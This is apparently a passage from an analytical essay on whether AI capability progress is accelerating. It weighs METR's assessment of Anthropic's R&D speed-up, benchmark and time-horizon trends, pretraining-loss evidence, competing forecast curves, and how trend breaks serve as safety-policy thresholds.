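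Naam is right that benchmark time horizons overstate how much real research an agent can do alone. OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. But at METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, a twelvefold gap is a lag of only about 13 months if agents improve at the same pace on real work.

### Is real work improving more slowly?

Naam argues that the speed-up is confined to tasks that are easy to score, because OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark extrapolations. The calculation from OpenAI's success rates partly supports this. Between March and October, the time horizon at 80% success rose only from 13 to 16 minutes, a doubling time of about 19 months. But at 50% success, the doubling time was about five months, close to the benchmark pace.

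METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success rates on its own tasks, so the difference here needs explaining. Agents may be getting better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones, which would matter a lot to anyone hoping to leave them unsupervised. Impossible tasks could produce the same pattern. If they made up 15% of the total in both months, the doubling time at 80% on the remaining tasks would be about seven months instead of 19. Either way, the 80% figures are much less certain than the 50% ones because they lie far below the two-hour tasks from which the calculation starts.

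Changes in what researchers delegate to agents affect all these estimates. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. If checks rose from 50% to 70% of a workload, with these coding tasks making up the rest, the combined success rate would rise from 52% to 63% even if the agents didn't improve. Delegating harder work as agents improve would push the rate down. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's mix of tasks did change, so better choices about what to delegate may explain part of the gain.

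Anthropic's internal figure rose even faster, with Claude leading 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's. Because a task counts only if Claude does most of it, steady progress from doing a third of each task to doing two-thirds would raise the figure from almost zero to almost 100%.

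OpenAI's monthly success rates begin in 2026, more than a year after the first reasoning models, so they can show that agents are improving at real research, but not whether the pace changed in 2024. A developer could find out by keeping a fixed sample of tasks its staff had delegated, with the original files and instructions, and running models from 2023 onwards on all of them. People would have to grade the results without knowing which model produced them. That would be slow and expensive, but it would measure both how well models perform and how quickly they improve on the same tasks.

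## Has progress sped up again since late 2025?

METR studied Anthropic from the inside for eleven weeks and concluded, in an assessment published on 5 November 2026, that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic released its first reasoning model during that earlier period, so this looks like a new speed-up, although one critic thinks it is the 2024 speed-up arriving late. Over the same months, the best public ECI score stayed close to a straight line.

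### What METR saw

Bot Mutiny, a website that reports on AI, summarises METR's work in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the work from 12 August to 29 October. It held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the staff's use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

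*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes measures of pre-training and RL, benchmark scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

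The figure of "about twice" is a judgment, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Outsiders can check little of the evidence behind it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose which findings depended on redacted material. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. As Globaia reports, METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal.

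### How Anthropic's index works

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the ECI, the AECI, which uses the same statistical method. According to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic fits the AECI to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

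METR uses a two-segment fit to estimate that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) reads the recent slope on METR's chart as about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier slope of about 15.

The earlier period starts around the release of Claude 3 Opus. Cotra explains that Anthropic's safety policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research. A baseline for that comparison should therefore end before AI agents became very useful. October 2025 is just about early enough, since the programmer Willison describes November 2025 as an inflection point for coding agents because of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1.

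October 2025 is therefore a sensible date for a break. But by the autumn of 2026 many people already thought that something had changed around then, so an interval that treats the date as known in advance would be too narrow. Across METR's alternative analyses, the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, a wider range than the 95% interval. TasteVal searched for a break without assuming its date and found one in December 2025 on one of its two measures.

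It is also uncertain whether the change is a one-time jump or a steeper slope. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, scored much higher than earlier Claude models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* takes its title from the size of that jump. As with the 2024 data, a fit that doesn't allow for a jump would show part of it as a steeper slope.

dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fitted well. When the slope changed ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, the factor was 1.69. According to Mowshowitz, the public models alone could fit a single jump with no lasting change of slope, but the unreleased models rule that out. The jump is therefore a reason to doubt the 1.9 more than a reason to doubt that Anthropic sped up.

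### From the February report to the August report

Anthropic had published estimates of its own acceleration before METR's assessment, and METR had criticised them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company argued that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

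According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, Anthropic began including the AECI in its system cards (the documents that accompany new models) with Mythos Preview. The company attributed the gains it could identify in that model to human research and said it had interviewed the people involved. Mowshowitz reports that later cards gave figures for the speed-up, with at least 1.5 in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Adding recent unreleased models raised the 1.7 to METR's figure of 1.9.

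The public version of the August risk report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed 2.

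METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This criticism is fair because nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. The wording mattered because a doubling is the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

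### How much of it comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Anthropic's spending on compute has been rising about fourfold a year, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But steady fourfold growth would support a steady pace of progress, so compute would have to grow even faster to explain a speed-up. dprkay notes that METR's statement may concern only the growth rate of compute, in which case one unusually large training run could still have contributed to the jump at Mythos Preview.

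METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. If Anthropic is improving its models at 1.9 times the old pace, AI assistance would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Without it, the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one.

The reasons for this estimate are redacted. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the full version, offers a way to judge how much help from AI it would take to double the pace. In this model, capability grows through more training compute and better algorithms. If each supplied half of the old pace, doubling the total without faster growth in compute would require the contribution from algorithms to triple, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the old pace. If algorithms supplied two-thirds of the old pace, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

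Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product:

rate ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same amount of compute, tripling the rate takes nine times the labour. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for the speed-up in algorithmic improvement, which would take four to nine times the labour. Sustaining the faster pace takes even more, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra roughly estimates that AI would need to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive.

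Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put the figure at about twelve, but people are poor judges of such things, and METR made the same objection to the survey in the February report. OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work in September, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. If a day of agent work were worth as much as a researcher's day, total labour would be about four times human labour alone, which is at the bottom of Cotra's first range. That assumption is generous because agents often need help, although they can also do some tasks much faster than people.

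The timing suggests that AI was not the main cause at first. METR thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and Anthropic says its researchers made the advances behind Mythos Preview without much help from AI. In February 2026, Claude still led less than 1% of Anthropic's research. One steady slope could describe the whole year only if AI assistance grew about as fast as the earlier causes faded. dprkay suggests a more gradual change, from about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 to about twice the old pace more recently.

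Some of Anthropic's staff also favour other explanations. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring as a main factor. Another favoured a cause unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted it. The 80% is therefore an informed guess by people who saw much more than the public. They also seem to have had little reason to exaggerate, since Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

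### A second measure: pretraining loss

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November 2026, provides evidence from another company and from a measure that doesn't use benchmarks. It gives the record of pretraining loss for OpenAI's base models, which are models that have gone through pre-training but not the later stages. The loss is low if a model gives a high probability to the words that actually come next in a text it has not seen. More exactly, software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For *N* tokens:

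loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives the right token a probability of 50% every time has a loss of 0.69. At 60%, the loss is 0.51. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so the first model has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measured the loss on its own code. METR used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

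The result is striking because steady investment normally brings smaller and smaller reductions in loss. The podcast CoRecursive describes the standard finding that loss falls as a power law in compute, data and model size. For example, if each fourfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 7%, and compute grows fourfold every year, a loss of 1.00 falls to 0.93, 0.86 and 0.80 over three years, with each reduction slightly smaller than the last. A sevenfold increase in the rate therefore suggests a large change in methods, data or the growth of compute.

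Loss has some advantages over benchmark scores for testing acceleration. It changes smoothly, doesn't saturate at 100% and doesn't depend on how long a model reasons before answering. According to Weights & Biases, the GPT-4.5 team preferred loss to task-based benchmarks as a core measure. Small reductions in loss can come with large improvements in a model's abilities.

For the same reason, loss falling seven times faster doesn't mean capability is improving seven times faster. Loss on one kind of text can also fall because the training data has become more like the test. AI now writes much of the code at leading developers, and if OpenAI's test code includes passages by its own models, later models in the same family may predict those passages especially well. Models can also split text into tokens differently, so a fair comparison has to measure loss per character. Nor can we infer the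 cause from loss alone, because a much larger training run would lower it, and so would better algorithms, whether people or AI discovered them.

The two companies' evidence therefore supports a recent change in how fast developers are improving their models, but it can't confirm the figure of 1.9. OpenAI's faster progress also began a few months after Anthropic's, and gains in base models take time to reach the released models that most benchmarks measure.

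### Why hasn't the public line bent?

A straight line fits the public data almost as well as a line with a bend, but a moderate speed-up is still possible. Fitting a line with a bend at 1 October 2025 to the 13 record-setting reasoning models in the Epoch AI data gives a rise of 12.5 points a year before that date and 16.9 afterwards, a factor of 1.35. If the errors are independent, the 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.95 to 1.9.

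| Data | Form of the change | Speed-up factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models (METR) | bend in October 2025 | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| AECI, all developers' models (METR) | bend in October 2025 | 1.4 | – |
| AECI, Anthropic's models (dprkay) | jump at Mythos Preview, then a new slope | 1.6 | – |
| Public ECI, Anthropic's records | bend around 1 October 2025 | 1.4 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
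| Public ECI, all records | bend around 1 October 2025 | 1.35 | 0.95 to 1.9 |

The intervals for the public index overlap with METR's, so the public data don't contradict a speed-up at Anthropic, but they make a doubling of the pace of progress across the whole field look unlikely. METR's time horizons also suggest that the pace hasn't doubled, because their recent doubling time of 3.6 months is about the same as for models from 2024 and 2025.

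Part of the difference comes from following one company instead of the best model from any developer. In early October 2025, Anthropic's best public model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its score of 146.9 was 3.4 points below that of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was 0.8 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, so Anthropic had gained about four points on OpenAI in eight months. Catching up raised Anthropic's slope but had no effect on the best-score line until Fable 5 took the lead.

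nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, uses this difference to argue against AI assistance as the cause. In a comment on METR's report, nostalgebraist says that the whole field's acceleration in 2024 was really OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's pace didn't change until late 2025. Each company roughly doubled its pace once. Perhaps, then, Anthropic simply got the benefit of large-scale RL for reasoning a year later than OpenAI did.

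The public scores only partly support this. The scores of Anthropic's record-setting models, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Fable 5, rose by 13.2 points a year before October 2025 and 18.4 points a year afterwards. The later rate is 1.4 times the earlier one, rather than double, or 1.2 times without Fable 5. Anthropic had also released a reasoning model in February 2025, eight months before the speed-up. OpenAI's pace seems to have increased again too. Its best score rose by about 13 points a year between o1-mini and GPT-5 Pro, and by about 17 points a year from there to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, although each rate depends on only two models.

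Late RL is still a plausible explanation for the first months of Anthropic's acceleration, when even METR thinks that factors other than AI mattered. It is harder to reconcile with METR's view of October 2026. METR saw how much compute Anthropic used for each kind of training, which nostalgebraist could not see, and still attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

Unreleased models explain some of the remaining difference. METR's chart includes them but the public index doesn't, so growing release delays would hide recent progress from the index. The delay would have had to grow by about three months over the year to make a true factor of 1.9 appear as 1.4. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about two months before it released Fable 5, so a growing delay could account for part of the gap but probably not all.

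Differences between the indexes may account for more. Internal benchmarks can be harder than public ones and so show differences between strong models that the public index misses. But Anthropic may train its models for the skills its own benchmarks measure, which would make them improve faster on the AECI than elsewhere. Outsiders can't tell which effect is larger without the benchmark results. OpenAI tracks its own "OpenAI ECI", according to the contents of its November report, but two private indexes with different benchmarks wouldn't show which effect is larger either.

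METR gives two possible explanations for why its factor falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers' models on Anthropic's index. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, in which case part of the 1.9 is an artefact. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case comparing them with other developers' models would hide some of Anthropic's progress. Since the lower factor appears on Anthropic's own index, the choice of index can't fully explain the difference between Anthropic and the field.

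There has also been little time for a bend to show. A change from 12.5 to 16.9 points a year adds only about one point to the best score after three months, and more than four after a year. One point is roughly the typical scatter around the line.

### Scores since September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, eleven months after the supposed change. Lee reports a score of 166 for Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The table extends the public trend from its fitted value of 151.3 on 1 October 2025 to Astra's release date.

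| Pace since October 2025 | Expected best score on 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged, at 12.5 points a year | 163 |
| 1.4 times as fast | 167 |
| 1.9 times as fast | 173 |

Astra's score is close to the prediction from a factor of 1.4, but it is also within a point of the single straight line, which had reached 165 by then. It differs most from the prediction from a factor of 1.9 for the field as a whole.

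In late October, according to Mantell and Stewart, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with Claude Fable 5.1, while Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared the lead. That put Fable 5.1 about two points above its score in Lee's article, because Epoch AI had re-estimated the scores. The revision is as large as the differences that would separate a straight line from a moderate bend, so a fair test has to refit the whole series on one version of the index rather than add the new scores to the August series.

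The lead changed again in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the ECI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch's own work. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics and 164 on software, while Fable 5.1 scored 167 on software, so which model leads still depends partly on the index's mix of benchmarks. If Anthropic's models keep improving faster than rival models, the best-score line will steepen once they hold the lead for longer, even if no company's progress speeds up further.

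## What does a change of pace imply for forecasts?

Small differences in pace lead to large differences in forecasts within a year or two. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours. If the best horizon doubles every seven months, it will be about 89 hours a year later (27 × 2^(12/7)). If it doubles every 3.6 months, it will be about 272 hours (27 × 2^(12/3.6)).

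The table extends both trends. It also shows two other cases, one in which the fast pace lasts only one more year and one in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Assumed pace | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 89 hours | 291 hours | 954 hours |
| Every 3.6 months for a year, then every 7 | 272 hours | 893 hours | 2,930 hours |
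| Every 3.6 months throughout | 272 hours | 2,740 hours | 27,600 hours |
| 3.6 months at first, each doubling 10% shorter | 389 hours | 37,200 hours | no finite value |

At 40 hours a week, 89 hours is just over two weeks of work and 272 hours is nearly seven. The second and third rows are identical for the first year, so no measurement before November 2027 could tell them apart. In the last row, the doublings take 3.6 months, 3.2 months, 2.9 months and so on. Infinitely many of these doublings fit into 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after three years. Real progress would have to leave that curve at some point, but we can't tell when from the curve itself.

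The starting value matters too, especially for near milestones. From 27 hours, a working month (167 hours) is about 18 months away on the slow trend and nine or ten months away on the fast one. A working year (2,000 hours) is 44 months away on the slow trend and 22 on the fast one. If the true horizon is half of 27 hours, every milestone arrives one doubling time later.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI in November 2026. After three more years, the best score would be 192 at 6 points a year or 216 at 14 points a year. If 5 points still match roughly one doubling of the time horizon, as Epoch AI found at the index's launch, the 24-point difference is nearly five doublings, or a time horizon about 28 times as long.

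### Why curves that agree on the past disagree on the future

Forecasts vary widely even among curves that fit the past well. The table below shows forecasts from four curves, all consistent with the 13 record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's September 2026 data. The first and last curves come from the ends of the 90% interval for how quickly the pace is changing.

| Curve | June 2026 (last record) | June 2027 | June 2028 | June 2029 |
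|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing gently | 161.5 | 173 | 183 | 191 |
| Straight line | 162.0 | 176 | 190 | 204 |
| Best-fitting quadratic | 162.5 | 180 | 200 | 223 |
| Accelerating strongly | 163.5 | 187 | 218 | 256 |

The four curves are within 2 points of each other at the last record but 65 points apart three years later. Fitting keeps them close to the same scores, but there are no data to constrain them after the last score. Far from the data, the gap between a straight line and a quadratic grows roughly with the square of the distance. For the best-fitting quadratic, this gap is 0.6 points in June 2026, then 4, 10 and 19 points in the following three years.

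Published prediction intervals usually leave out the possibility that the pace will change, which is what a forecaster most needs to know about after a trend break. Epoch AI calculates its interval by refitting only straight-line trends, so the interval covers only errors in the scores and the slope.

### How did earlier forecasts do?

Ho and colleagues extended a trend from September 2024 and slightly underestimated the following year's models. A straight line drawn at the same time through the six records from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have missed by much more. It reaches 134 in August 2025, 16 points below GPT-5's score. The size of the error depended on which earlier models the forecaster included.

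In January, Cotra's median forecast for 2026 was a horizon of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. After METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra guessed in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December, more than twice the January forecast's 80th percentile.

There were good reasons to revise the guess. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. The new guess was also close to a simple extrapolation, since a time horizon of 12 hours in February that doubles every 3.6 months reaches 96 hours at the end of the year.

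METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to the forecast Cotra abandoned than to the revised one. Another six weeks of growth at the fast pace would raise it only to about 35 hours, still inside the January range. The comparison is rough because METR had moved to new, harder tasks by then, and the same models might have scored above 27 hours on the old ones. But much of the revision depended on one noisy measurement. METR later lowered its estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours and 38 minutes, which would have cut the extrapolation from 96 hours to 61.

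Epoch AI's September 2026 line missed in the other direction. It forecast a score of 169 for 3 December, with a 90% interval of 165 to 175. Bogaart and colleagues reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. On that date the line was at 168 and the top of the interval was just under 174, so the score was 6 points above the line and at the upper edge of the interval.

Part of the excess comes from re-estimating the scores, which raised GPT-6 Astra from the 166 that Lee reported to 169 and Claude Fable 5.1 by about 2 points. Subtracting 2 or 3 points from Fable 5.2 to match the September version leaves it at 171 or 172, still above the line but well inside the interval. Bogaart and colleagues connect the result with the debate about AI speeding up AI research, but caution that it is only one data point.

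### Is the faster pace temporary?

If developers can no longer increase RL training as fast as they did when it was small, progress should slow. As a rough calculation, suppose that RL compute grows tenfold every four months, and that each tenfold increase adds the same number of points to the ECI. RL compute then goes through three tenfold increases a year. Once it can grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year, it goes through only 0.6 of a tenfold increase, so it adds about a fifth as many points a year as before.

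RL's contribution would therefore fall by four-fifths. If RL supplied 8 of the current 14 points a year and everything else supplied the other 6, which was the earlier pace, the new pace would be 7.6 points a year. Progress would slow to roughly half its current pace, and the gains already made would remain.

The argument is sound about costs, but the slowdown it predicts is late. If it had begun in January 2026, the best score in early November would have been about 162, but Fable 5.2 scored at least 9 points more, even after adjusting for changes to the index. Either developers still had room to increase RL, or other improvements made up for the lack of room. The calculation also treats the benefit of each tenfold increase as fixed, though better training methods could raise it.

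Faster growth in the supply of chips probably doesn't explain the sustained pace. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Capability gains sped up while this growth slowed. But individual developers can increase their share of the total, so the capacity available to any one of them could grow faster than the global figure.

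### The S-curve model and its forecast

Ge and colleagues predict a plateau instead of a slower rise. Their simplest model makes the time horizon *h* an S-curve in the release date *d*:

*h* = γ · σ(δ₁*d* + δ₂)

Here σ is the logistic function, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and the date of the turning point. Their preferred model, the product of ordinary progress and reasoning, gives ordinary progress (*b*) and reasoning (*r*) an S-curve each:

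*b*(*d*) = σ(δ₁*d* + δ₂)

*r*(*d*) = σ(θ₁*d* + θ₂)

They also tried exponential curves and flexible splines for *b* and *r*. The table shows the mean squared errors they report, converted into typical errors in minutes.

| Model | Typical error |
|---|---|
| One S-curve | 5 minutes |
| Product of two S-curves | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 18 minutes |
| Product using splines | 23 minutes |
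| Product using exponentials | 54 minutes |

These errors can't show which shape is right. The product of exponentials approaches METR's single exponential as reasoning's contribution shrinks to nothing, so it should be able to fit at least as well. Its typical error is three times as large as the single exponential's because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the models' success rates on tasks, while METR fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon. Only the single S-curve was fitted to minimise the error in minutes, so it naturally has the smallest. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that the preferred model has more parameters.

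One argument for a plateau uses a theorem about a simplified case, in which capability is the product of *k* S-curves with evenly spaced turning points. Before the first turning point, every factor grows exponentially, so the product grows like e^(*kx*), where *x* is time. At each turning point, one more factor starts to level off, and the growth rate of the product falls from *k* to *k* − 1, then *k* − 2, and finally to zero.

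On a logarithmic chart, this simplified curve bends only downwards. METR's data bend upwards in 2024, so the theorem alone cannot explain the speed-up. The model with real data can explain it, because it adds reasoning only when the first reasoning models appear. A technology can raise the growth rate only if it arrives partway through.

Results from 2026 can also test the model's forecast. Its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. Starting from GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes, a seven-month doubling time gives a horizon of about 6.7 hours on that date. By then both of the model's S-curves have passed their turning points, the second on 6 June. An S-curve can at most double after its turning point, so their product could at most quadruple, to about 27 hours. It would level off nearer 13 hours if progress in ordinary models was almost over,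 as the model's early turning point for them suggests.

METR's November result of 27 hours, less than five months after the projected slowdown, is at the extreme upper limit of what this fit allows. Opus 4.6 was already well above the curve in February. Its time horizon was 12 hours, or 7.6 after METR's correction, while a seven-month doubling time from GPT-5 implied about four. The change of tasks makes the November comparison inexact, but neither the time horizon nor the ECI shows any sign of the forecast plateau.

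This counts against the fitted dates more than against the idea that progress follows S-curves. Someone who believes in S-curves can move the reasoning curve's turning point later, or add a third curve for a newer technology. Ge and colleagues say that progress continues if another breakthrough comes, and that the data can't show whether one will. But without a limit on how many curves a forecaster may add, the theory can fit any history and so predicts very little.

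### Could AI research keep the pace rising?

The opposing argument is that better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The 2024 speed-up began more than a year before coding agents became very useful to researchers, so it can't be an example of this effect. The acceleration at Anthropic since late 2025 may be an example, because METR tentatively attributes most of it to AI assistance. According to Mowshowitz, METR also saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

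Some forecasts based on this argument give such short timelines because each increase in pace shortens the next step. Suppose that a certain amount of progress takes one year and doubles the pace. The same amount then takes six months. If the pace keeps doubling with each step, the next takes three months, and so on, so all the steps after the first take one more year in total. Cotra's remark that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year rests on this kind of compounding.

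The conclusion is very sensitive to how much each step raises the pace. If each step multiplies the pace by *m*, and the first step took one year, the remaining steps take 1/(*m* − 1) years in total.

| Pace multiplied at each step by | Time for all remaining steps |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 year |
| 1.4 | 2.5 years |
| 1.1 | 10 years |
| 1 or less | no limit |

The value of *m* depends on how much useful research labour each improvement in AI adds. Under the square-root rule used earlier for Anthropic's research, doubling this labour multiplies the rate of discovery by only 1.4 if experiment compute stays the same. If researchers also use up the easiest ideas, *m* could fall to 1 or below, and the acceleration would fade. METR found no bottleneck over one year, which is some evidence that this is not happening yet, but a naive extrapolation holds only if it also doesn't happen over many further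 steps.

Cotra gives a separate reason that time horizons might grow faster than exponentially. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long software project usually consists of smaller pieces. If agents can reliably complete 80-hour tasks, some could manage a much larger project by dividing it among the others. The length of task they could finish would jump without a matching jump in underlying ability. Cotra doubts that this will work completely, because dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months. A colleague of Cotra's suggests measuring difficulty instead by how long a large team would take, which would remove most of the jump.

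These arguments are compatible. RL could run into its cost limit while AI assistance speeds up other research. If the two effects cancelled out, the best score could stay near its current straight line for years, but that steady trend would be a poor guide to what happens when one of the effects ends.

### Using a trend break as a policy trigger

Several AI developers have promised to add safeguards when their models cross certain capability thresholds, and some now define one of those thresholds by the pace of progress. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies' thresholds are hard to compare and often depend on internal tests that outsiders can't check. It proposes common minimum thresholds that any company could make stricter.

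For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the proposal starts from the expected harm. For automated AI research, it uses the rate of progress, because this research has no single route to harm, though it could make many other risks worse. The procedure has three steps: choose a measure of AI progress, establish a baseline trend, and check whether new models break it. The proposed threshold is progress five times faster than the trend for three months.

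The result depends heavily on the baseline, as the two main measures of progress show.

| Baseline | Normal change in three months | Change that would meet the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, 6 points a year | 1.5 points | 7.5 points |
| ECI, 14 points a year | 3.5 points | 17.5 points |
| Time horizon doubling every 7 months | 1.3 times as long | 4.4 times as long |
| Time horizon doubling every 3.6 months | 1.8 times as long | 18 times as long |

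The best ECI score rose from 169 to 174 in the 67 days between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, a rate of 27 points a year. That is about twice the recent trend and 4.5 times the older one. Another month at that rate would come close to triggering an alarm if the older trend is the baseline, but not if the recent one is.

A high multiple produces few false alarms. Record scores typically differ from the trend line by about 1.2 points, so chance alone can easily add 2 points to a three-month gain but will almost never add the 14 needed to reach five times the trend. A threshold of twice the trend would need only 3.5 extra points, and changes to the index have been nearly that large. But a high multiple also delays the alarm until after three months at five times the old pace, which is as much progress as the old trend would produce in 15 months.

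An auditor would also have to decide whether to update the baseline. If the pace doubled every year and the auditor compared each year with the one before, the ratio would always be two and would never trigger the alarm. If the auditor kept the original trend as the baseline, the ratio would pass five in less than two and a half years.

Anthropic's own threshold is twice the pace of progress from before AI contributed much to the research, so it has a fixed baseline and a lower multiple. The version in force since July 2026, which Cotra quotes, counts expected progress as well as observed progress. AI must also plausibly be the cause, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

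In a securities filing in early November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment and concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

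If expectations count, a company can act before the faster progress arrives, which a test of past scores doesn't allow. But the trigger then depends on the company's forecast, which is sensitive to the choice of trend and which outsiders can't check. A company that preferred to wait could choose a more cautious forecast. The common threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose would be easier to audit, but it would not have been reached in November. METR's estimate for Anthropic's index, 1.9 times the earlier pace, is almost at the company's threshold but less than halfway to the common one.
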